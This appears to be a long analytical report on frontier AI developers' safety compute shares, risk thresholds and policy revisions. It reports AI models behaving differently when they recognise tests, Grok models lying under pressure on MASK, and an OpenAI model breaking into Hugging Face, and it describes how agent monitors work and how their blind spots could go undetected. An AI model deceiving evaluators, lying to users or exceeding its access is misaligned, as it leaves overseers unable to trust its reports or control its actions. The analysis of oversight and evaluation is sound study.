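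OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already replied to Leike in public. They wrote that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model, and described a plan that emphasized testing models under development over theoretical work for future ones.

Later that summer, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. He presented this as the promise of July 2023, but it also counted safety work on current products, which the original announcement had treated as separate. OpenAI could therefore meet the new version without giving any more compute to the problem it had originally named.

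### Anthropic's published share

Anthropic has reported, after the fact, the share of its research compute that went to safety. This avoids the problem of a promise that nobody can interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for developers to measure: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development (R&D) in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. Within the part of that research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12 percent.

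The two percentages can't be added together, because the AI-driven work is part of the total. They also limit how large that part can be. If AI-driven work had used half of all research compute, the safety work within it would account for the whole 6 percent. If it had used a quarter, safety work would have used about 4 percent of the remaining research compute.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure of safety investment because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on chips. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) also reports that safety research usually needs less compute than training the largest models. A low share of compute is therefore weaker evidence of neglect than it seems.

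A single week is also a small sample, and the safety share can change for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose a company uses 100 units of research compute in an ordinary week, 6 of them for safety. If it starts a large training run that adds 50 units, the safety share falls to 4 percent, although the safety researchers still have their 6 units. When the run ends, the share rises again and the company appears to care more about safety. A company that chose which week to report afterwards could pick one with a high share. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it plans to publish the figures regularly and let outside evaluators monitor them, which would make it harder to do.

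### How the denominator changes the answer

Other people can easily misstate the denominator when they repeat percentages like these. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research. Read literally, this changes the denominator from research compute to all compute, and the numerator from safety work in general to monitoring.

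Anthropic's finances show how much this matters. Using the prospectus the company filed before offering its shares to the public, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Six percent of that $5.93 billion is about $0.36 billion.

| Total | January to June 2026 | $0.36 billion as a share |
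|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use (estimate) | $5.93 billion | 6% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 4% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |

The $0.36 billion is a calculation, not a figure from Anthropic. It assumes that the sample week was typical of the half-year, although it fell two weeks after that period ended. It also assumes that the two categories match, but "internal use" may include employees using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for ordinary office work. The $5.93 billion is a minimum because Tom's Hardware subtracted the highest likely cost of serving free users. If free users had cost nothing, the safety figure would rise to $0.39 billion, or 4.4 percent of all compute.

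Misreading the percentage would change the estimate much more than these uncertainties do. If safety had received 6 to 12 percent of all compute, that share would have cost between $0.54 billion and $1.07 billion. The upper figure is three times the estimate in the table.

All of these shares leave out staff. In 2025, compute and infrastructure made up $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses, as The Indian Express reported from a draft of the prospectus, so more than two-fifths of its expenses went to other things. Suppose a laboratory spends $6 billion on research compute and $2 billion on researchers, and safety takes 6 percent of the compute and 15 percent of the researchers. Safety's share of the combined budget is then about 8 percent. A share based on compute alone can therefore understate a company's safety effort when safety takes a larger share of its researchers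 than of its compute.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus has to describe a company's costs and risks, so it is a natural place to look for a safety budget. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September. Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 pages in the draft's main body to risks, and 48 to its business. It called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and told investors that the returns on them were unclear, but it did not disclose how much it spent on safety research.

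Anthropic also wrote in the draft that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue. Safety research competes with the development of those models for the same compute, money and researchers. Anthropic said it believed the market would reward safe AI, which would give investors a reason to welcome safety spending. But it also said that returns are unclear, and investors would have a reason to want the spending cut if the market does not reward safety.

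Its founders would have some protection from that pressure. Under the planned share structure, they would keep 50.1 percent of the votes on important matters, and the company warned investors that its decisions might reduce the value of their shares. This could protect a safety budget from shareholders, but the people who already set the budget would still decide its size.

Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The three main costs in the filing are serving customers, R&D, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic describes its compute as one resource shared across all its work, and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving.

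Where a company publishes a number affects how much outsiders should trust it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for measuring and slowing AI development, Dean and Larsen (2026) recommend that developers report their use of compute where misreporting is punished, such as in their financial disclosures. Anthropic published its 6 percent figure on its own website. Its draft prospectus had no figure for safety research, and a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. The omission may have an innocent explanation. Anthropic has noted that developers have no standard method for these measurements, and lawyers are reluctant to put a number in a prospectus when nobody has agreed on what it includes.

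### What counts as safety

Agreeing on what counts as safety spending is hard because much of the work also serves a commercial purpose. Training models to refuse requests for help with crimes reduces the risk of misuse, but a company would do some of this anyway to avoid bad publicity and keep its business customers. Securing a model's weights against theft keeps them from competitors as well as from criminals and hostile governments.

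Alignment research is the hardest to classify. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer, began as a way to make AI systems follow human intentions, but it also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. A laboratory could reasonably count this work as safety research, product development, or partly each.

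Dean and Larsen propose a strict rule that counts compute as "capabilities" if the work makes AI more capable at all, even if it also improves safety. Research with minimal effects on capabilities goes into a separate category, as do safeguard classifiers, which are programs that check customers' use of a model for signs of misuse. They concede that the boundary is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases.

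They illustrate the scheme with an example company that gives 64 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to safeguard classifiers. Most of the remainder serves customers or sits idle. If all of the other research is about safety, and if a tenth of the capabilities research also has a safety purpose (an invented figure), the company could choose among these safety shares:

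| Work counted as safety | Total | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | All compute | 4% |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | Research compute | 5.9% |
| The same, plus a tenth of capabilities research | Research compute | 15.3% |
| The same, plus safeguard classifiers | Research and classifier compute | 20% |

The company could truthfully publish any figure from 4 to 20 percent without changing how it uses its chips. A change in the figure from year to year would be just as hard to interpret unless the company kept its definitions fixed.

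Anthropic argues that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is plausible for total compute, because chips are physical objects that draw power and appear on invoices. But an inspector who confirms that 10,000 chips ran for a week still has to find out what they were running, and whether it was safety work is partly a matter of judgment.

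Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job with its owner, code and data, and publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capabilities category, so that outsiders can see whether "safety" projects look like product work. Misclassification is still one of the attacks that worry them most. They note that it can happen without deliberate deception when employees know which category looks better.

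With further auditing, they think the error could be kept to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead. The scheme is meant to check whether a developer has slowed down. In their example, the developer cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of compute (including customer data used for training) to 20 percent, and an error of 6 percent would be tolerable for checking a cut that large. But if the figure means 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than the share the example company uses for all its safety research.

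### Running costs that a research budget misses

Some of the most expensive safety measures, such as OpenAI's new monitoring, aren't research. Constantin reports that the monitoring examines a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. Since 7 August 2026, it has also applied to Astra whenever that model uses tools.

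The overhead of about 20 percent applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, not to all of its compute. If that work used 30 percent of the company's compute, for example, monitoring it would add another 6 percent. A budget for safety research would not include this overhead, although it continues for as long as the models run.

Counting monitoring costs as safety spending would create its own distortions. These costs rise with the amount of monitored work, so a developer that trained twice as many dangerous models would report twice as much safety spending. They fall when engineers find a cheaper method that catches just as much, so a developer that wanted to report a high share of spending on safety would have little reason to look for one.

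Anthropic also monitors its own AI agents. Mint reports that about 30,000 of them were working at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform, and that a monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. Infobae lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted in its 6 percent. These examples don't show whether the figure also includes the monitoring, so a reader can't compare Anthropic's share with OpenAI's overhead to tell which company does more.

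### The call for one third

In the 2024 paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to give at least one third of their AI R&D budgets to safety and ethical use. They argued that safety research was falling behind, and estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety. Several of the problems they described, such as overseeing systems more capable than their overseers, still lacked solutions. They thought safety deserved funding comparable to what developers spent on making AI more capable.

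One third of Anthropic's estimated $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use would be just under $2 billion for the half-year, about five and a half times the $0.36 billion calculated above. The comparison is rough because the proposal applies to whole budgets, including salaries, and "ethical use" covers more than Anthropic's safety category seems to.

The case for a large target is strongest if more money and compute would solve the open problems. One of Kahn's sources gives some support for this, saying that the shortage of chips had held back the OpenAI team's more ambitious ideas. In Gan's model, however, extra compute speeds up safety learning only slightly, and nobody has measured the true rate. The one-third target is best understood as a judgment about priorities, and a developer could get partway to it by reclassifying work, as the example company did when it went from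 4 to 20 percent.

### Spending and risk reduction

Even a complete and honest budget measures only effort. The previous section gave theoretical reasons why risk can't be inferred from it, and recent experience at these companies provides some practical ones.

Developers spend their safety budgets where they expect danger, and they can misjudge where it is. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A larger monitoring budget would not have helped if OpenAI had spent it on the models it already considered dangerous.

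Safety spending can also produce less knowledge than it seems to. Anthropic warned investors that its models' possible awareness of being tested is a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety. If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, more tests of the same kind reveal little about how it behaves otherwise. A developer could double its evaluation budget and become more confident in a model's safety without having better evidence for it.

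A team can sometimes achieve a good deal on a small budget. OpenAI's team was short of chips, but in December 2023 it published a paper on experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one.

The value of the same safety spending also depends on the initial risk. In Gan's model, spending more on safety early on lowers the high chance of catastrophe described earlier by 24 percentage points. When the initial risk is lower, it lowers the chance by only 11 points, from 25 to 14 percent, with the same limit on lost customer service.

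Measures of how well safeguards work would come closer to what outsiders want to know. Anthropic reports the coverage of its agent monitoring (how much of the agents' activity is monitored), its latency (how quickly the monitors respond) and how often the monitors pass a case on for review. In August its monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or roughly 21,000. A second system, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about 100,000 records a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

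These numbers are more informative about the monitoring than its cost would be, but they are still ambiguous. The rate of blocked actions could be low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed most of what they did wrong. To find out which, somebody would have to plant harmful actions among the ordinary ones and count how many got through.

Two measures proposed for another purpose would at least give a fuller picture of safety effort. To track the automation of AI research and its effects, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests recording how researchers divide their time and how much R&D spending goes to capital, such as chips, compared with labor. Records of researchers' time would capture the safety work done by people, which a compute share misses. The split between capital and labor would indicate how much is being missed. If AI agents take over more of the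 work, spending will move from salaries to chips, and a compute share will become a better measure of safety effort.

The proposal recommends combining several measures because none tracks automation perfectly. It accepts that some may be too sensitive to publish and should go only to governments or independent auditors. Companies might well object to publishing detailed records of staff time and compute, since these could show competitors what the companies plan to build next.

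## How risk thresholds are written and tested

A risk threshold, unlike a safety budget, refers to the danger itself. To get from a danger to a decision about a particular model, the developer picks a scenario to worry about, describes the ability that would make it possible, chooses tests, interprets the results, adds safeguards and decides whether it can accept the remaining risk. Its own staff make nearly all of these choices.

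### From scenario to release

Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons is based on a scenario in which people who aren't specialists carry out an attack. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, sets the threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose the wording. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

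The description does not specify how much help is significant. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was "hard to be confident" whether a model passes this threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and so settles such doubts.

Anthropic's policy doesn't name the tests that will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The company says it cannot yet specify them in much detail, so its experts choose them later. Their choice matters a great deal for biological weapons, because an attacker has to succeed at every stage. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages, from planning and acquiring materials to delivery and avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each.

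As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose an attack has four stages, and a novice has a 50 percent chance of planning it correctly, a 10 percent chance of getting the materials, a 5 percent chance of producing a usable weapon and a 10 percent chance of delivering it. The chance of completing all four is 1 in 4,000. A model that makes the plan perfect raises this only to 1 in 2,000. A model that instead raises the chance of producing a usable weapon to 50 percent raises the overall chance to 1 in 400.

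Most existing tests measure planning and related knowledge. The best models have reached the top of the scale on written questions about planning, and they score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology problems, compared with about 22 percent for experts. None of the tests that Anterola and colleagues assessed measures delivery specifically. The closest thing to a test of the whole process is a trial comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. Only Anthropic runs such trials with experts. Help from Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, multiplied scores by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 six months later multiplied them by 1.97, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so outsiders can't tell whether the true effect was below 2. Models that recognize they are being tested weaken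 the evidence further, and Anterola and colleagues note that this could explain why Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did slightly worse than Opus 4.5.

Developers then have to judge what the results mean. Anthropic provisionally placed Opus 4 at the lower threshold because its tests could not rule out the danger. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology in August 2025 while saying it had no "definitive evidence" for this. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its comparable threshold. The models may have differed in capability, or the companies may have used different tests. They may also have disagreed about the burden of proof. A company that treats a threshold as crossed unless it can show the model is safe will report more crossings than one that first requires evidence of danger.

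Labeling a model high-risk before there is proof is good for safety, but outsiders then learn less about the model from the label. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI is planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76 percent for another OpenAI model in November. If every new model gets the same label, outsiders can't use it to tell a model that barely qualifies from one far above the threshold.

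OpenAI's first assessment of Astra also involved judgment. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. No score determines how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be.

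Once Anthropic decides that a model has reached the lower biological threshold, the company must apply its ASL-3 protections. These include programs that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions only for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the blocks, and security against theft of the model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists these protections among the measures that Anthropic commits to regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic may change the details as long as the protection stays equally strong, and it judges that strength itself. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises a similar question about OpenAI's safeguards. It calls the directions for preventing misuse fine but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

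Anthropic's staff then assess the residual risk in a report that the company publishes every three to six months. The policy sets no numerical limit on this risk. Anterola and colleagues show how demanding such a limit could be, using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. With inputs they chose themselves, they estimate that public access to a model with its hacking ability would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime damage. Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5 percent of the exposure to bring this below $1 billion. The estimate is rough and ignores how the same model could help defenders, but a developer that claims its safeguards are sufficient is implicitly claiming that they remove a large enough share of the risk.

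The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, weighing the remaining risk against the benefits. The board and the trust learn of the decision promptly, but they must approve the risk report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway.

OpenAI's leaders also make the final decisions, including how much residual risk to accept, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). They can decide without the company's Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee can review their decisions and the board can reverse them. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework refers only to an "appropriate governance function", so readers can't tell who decides.

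### Anthropic's second biological level

Anthropic's upper level concerns weapons that don't yet exist and could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The assumed attackers are a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. A model reaches this level if the team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred, to design, test, produce and spread such a weapon. The baseline is a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

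The lower level is therefore about how many people could carry out a known kind of attack, while the upper level is about how destructive the worst attack could be. A model might reach the lower level by explaining established methods clearly. To reach the upper level, it would need to solve problems that very few scientists can solve.

Anthropic adopted this wording in May 2026. The earlier text set the upper level at significant help to capable attackers. Anthropic acknowledged in April that "many models already" gave such help by the plain wording, but it considered this reading too literal and judged that its newest model had not reached the level. Anthropic (2026) says the revision is meant to track the relevant danger more closely. The new text is more precise about the attackers, the task and the comparison. But nobody can safely test a model by having a team build a new weapon with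 it, so the decision still depends on indirect evidence.

At this level, Anthropic commits to protections at least as strong as those at the lower level, applied to more kinds of use. It recommends a higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get around the safeguards reliably, but says it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally.

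### What four companies wrote

The table summarizes the risk thresholds of Anthropic (as worded in July 2026), OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025).

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
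| New biological or chemical weapons | The model replaces a world-leading specialist | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model does all the engineering alone | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automated attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automated discovery and use of flaws. Critical: see Astra above | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
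| Automated AI research | The model replaces all the company's researchers, or progress doubles largely because of automation | A new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

Two of these columns may not stay current. OpenAI is rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August, and Google DeepMind issued a newer version of its framework in April 2026.

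Meta based its thresholds on outcomes it wanted to prevent. One, in the 2025 wording that Stelling and colleagues quote, was the fully automated takeover of a large company's well-protected network. Meta listed similar outcomes for chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated AI research. A model met a threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. To check this, someone outside Meta would have to show both that the model made the attack possible and that no other available tool did. Meta has since revised its framework.

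OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks is one of the easier ones for outsiders to check because it describes behavior that testers can observe. Testers use a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over. According to Anterola and colleagues, no model released before 2026 had completed all of them. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Britain's AI Security Institute tested, did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so it didn't require either step for Mythos Preview, the stronger model. Anthropic could still take precautions, but outsiders had no published rule to hold it to.

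Even here, the tester's choices affect the result. If the tester runs only ten attempts, two successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Models also get further with more computing power. Raising the allowance tenfold improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that doesn't fix the allowance in advance could therefore find a model above or below the threshold depending on how much computing power it uses. Someone must also decide whether a simulated network is "reasonably hardened". The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the threshold requires a model to automate hacking, although models might make human hackers far more dangerous before they reach that point.

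Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to check because it refers to the harm that would follow, which an outsider would first have to estimate. Stelling and colleagues also found that the company doesn't define severe harm, so the outsider wouldn't know what to compare the estimate with. The same model could therefore qualify as High at OpenAI without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, even if both companies applied their own rules correctly.

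The biological thresholds look the most similar as written, at least at the lower level, but they are the hardest for outsiders to check. No public test covers the whole process, and Anthropic hasn't published enough for others to repeat its trials. Outsiders usually have access only to the released model, with its safeguards on. If it refuses to answer, they still don't know what it could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights.

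### A doubling of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual in containing numbers. A model reaches it if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other way to reach it is a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such a contribution.
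- Automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, to the point where progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years used to. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubled progress would therefore bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in one year. Researchers working twice as fast wouldn't necessarily double progress, because twice the work doesn't always bring twice the results. Anthropic added this clarification in April 2026, after readers pointed out that the earlier text could mean either doubled progress or doubled research speed.

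OpenAI's threshold may be close to Anthropic's, although its figure of one-fifth of the time looks much more demanding. Anterola and colleagues compare the extra progress each implies. On their reading, Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which yields one extra year's worth. If "several months" at OpenAI means three, progress at five times the normal rate over that period yields four extra quarters' worth, which is also one year's. The comparison assumes that both companies start from the same normal rate.

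They also did this calculation for Mythos Preview, using an index that combines many capability tests. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 134 days from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The rate between two earlier models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4 points a year. Progress had therefore sped up by a factor of about 2.7, well short of the factor of five that Anterola and colleagues propose as a common threshold for the industry.

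A factor of 2.7 is more than double, though, so on this measure Anthropic's models had been improving faster than its first condition requires. This doesn't show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The period was short, and the earlier rate came from only two models, not three generations. Anterola and colleagues also took the scores somewhat imprecisely from Anthropic's published document. Most importantly, the calculation doesn't test the second condition, because a company could speed up just as much by buying far more chips, without any automation.

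An outsider can estimate the speed of progress but not its cause, because that requires knowing what Anthropic's researchers and AI systems did each day. Even people with that information find the judgment hard. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

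### Grading the documents

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organization that studies how AI companies manage risk, compared the frameworks more systematically in December 2025. They graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: how a company identifies risks, how it analyzes them, how it reduces them and who oversees the work. Each framework received a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and a firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may" do something. One researcher scored the frameworks first, and others checked the scores for consistency. The team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

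Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and OpenAI was second, at 33. G42 of the United Arab Emirates scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere scored lowest, at 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent.

A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion in the group covering thresholds would score only 39 percent, the lowest of any group. The equivalent score for oversight is 75 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow risk committees and audits from other industries, but that nobody may yet know how to set a good threshold for AI.

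All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on stating their risk tolerance, and none expressed it as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI came closer than most by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it didn't state what chance of such harm it would accept. Eight companies scored 10 percent or less on setting numerical capability thresholds. No company set a numerical standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that may get past them.

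SaferAI's grades measure what companies wrote, so a company with careful habits and a short document scores badly. They also don't measure whether a threshold is in the right place, so a company could earn a good grade for a clear limit that even a dangerous model would never reach. Graders can disagree considerably. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5, partly because it covers more than the frameworks. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. The version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI graded is no longer in force.

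### A numerical limit at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI scored 16 percent, but it had published one of the few limits that anyone could check against a number. In July 2025 it released its model Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests (Fortune, 2025), even though it had signed the Seoul commitments to be open about risks. In August it published a risk management framework and its first model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results.

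xAI's safety framework made release conditional on "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", as quoted in the critical essay *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. MASK is a benchmark that pressures a model to lie and checks whether its answer contradicts the one it gives without that pressure. The limit allowed a model to lie in almost half the cases. xAI planned to add thresholds based on other tests.

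| Model | Reported dishonesty rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Within the limit |
| Coding model | 71.9% | Over the limit, but xAI treated it as out of scope |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | 46% | Within the limit |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning first | 49% | Within the limit |

The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports the figures for Grok 4 and Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) describes the tests as largely similar to those for Grok 4.

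xAI's reason for measuring dishonesty at all is clearest in the document that replaced the framework at the end of 2025. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) explains that the company tests individual behaviors because different behaviors make different disasters more likely. Greater hacking ability, for instance, raises the danger of an AI system acting against its owners but hardly affects bioterrorism. A tendency to deceive users is one of the behaviors it looks for. As for the coding model, xAI's position was that people would use it to write software and not as a general assistant, so its MASK result was not a serious concern.

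Because the limit was a number, anyone could see that the coding model was almost 22 points over it. They could also see that the main model had become less honest between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 and was within the limit by only one point. If the limit had been "acceptably honest", xAI could have described all four results in the same way. Other researchers can also run a public benchmark themselves if they have access to the same version of the model and use the same settings.

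Grok 4.1's result was only one point below xAI's 50 percent limit. If a test has 1,000 questions, chance alone can move a result near 50 percent by about three points in either direction, so a repeat of the test could easily have put the model over the limit. xAI kept to its rule as written, but the result doesn't show that the true rate was below half.

The choice of test is a bigger weakness. The essay argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk", the danger that an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own. A model could do badly on MASK by lying when a user pushes it to, yet never sabotage anything, or do well despite having dangerous aims. xAI's choice has some merit, because people who rely on a model's own reports need those reports to be true. But the benchmark provides no basis for treating 49 percent as safe enough for release and 51 percent as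 too dangerous.

The exemption for the coding model shows that an outsider could check the number but had no way to contest xAI's decision about where it applied. The limit, as the essay quotes it, applied to "system deployment", which seems broad enough to include a coding tool. Coding models increasingly work alone for long periods, and one that misreports what it has changed or tested could do a good deal of damage, even if the programmer using it doesn't care whether it would lie about politics.

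Developers can also change how they group their results. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) groups safety-related behavior under malicious use and loss of control, whereas the earlier cards used abuse potential and concerning propensities. The new headings may well be better, but outsiders can follow a limit from one model to the next only if the developer keeps reporting the same test. xAI could have prevented most of the argument over the coding model by naming the products the limit covered, the test version and the test settings before it had any results.

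## What developers did when thresholds began to bind

A limit that a developer sets before seeing results is useful only if the developer keeps to it afterwards. This was easy until 2025, because no model had reached the levels that called for expensive safeguards. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened several of their rules, but they have also stopped training runs and held back models they could have sold.

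The rewriting has two possible explanations. Developers wrote the first frameworks with little experience, so they may have corrected mistakes as they learned. Or they may have dropped promises that got in their way, as the theory of commitment predicts. Five things about a revision help to tell learning from erosion:

- Direction. A developer correcting honest mistakes should find some limits too strict and others too loose.
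- Timing. A change looks worse if it comes just before a release that the old wording would have obstructed.
- Notice. A developer with good reasons can announce a change weeks ahead and let critics respond.
- Evidence. New measurements support a change better than an argument the developer could have made at the start.
- The old standard. If the developer already met it, the change gained the company little at the time.

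None of these is conclusive on its own. If a company releases a major model every ten weeks, for example, a revision made on a random date has about a one-in-nine chance of falling within the eight days before a release. Companies also apply their rules most closely just before a release, which is when they would notice faults in those rules.

### Anthropic's changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was specific enough that breaches could be identified. It required the company to test its models every three months and show a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the next threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that one round of tests had been three days late, some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and the tests in one area hadn't been designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed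 minimal risk.

On the same day, Anthropic extended the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results. It explained that the three-month schedule had favored frequent tests over thorough ones, and that nobody could yet calculate a reliable buffer. These are plausible lessons, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed lapses that outsiders would probably never have discovered. But violations of the new rules are harder to prove, because people can argue indefinitely about whether an informal estimate is good enough, while anyone with the dates can tell that a test is three days late.

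In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time it reached the third, ASL-3. This would have kept the company from reaching one level without knowing what the next required. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic withdrew the commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels. The changelog at the end of the policy records the withdrawal, but the summary on Anthropic's public updates page mentions only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards.

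Claude Opus 4 came out 52 days later with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused Anthropic of releasing it without keeping the 2023 promise. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests meant to show that a model was approaching those thresholds. Anthropic had therefore kept part of its original promise.

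Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. The standard specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The earlier version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees under a government's influence. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

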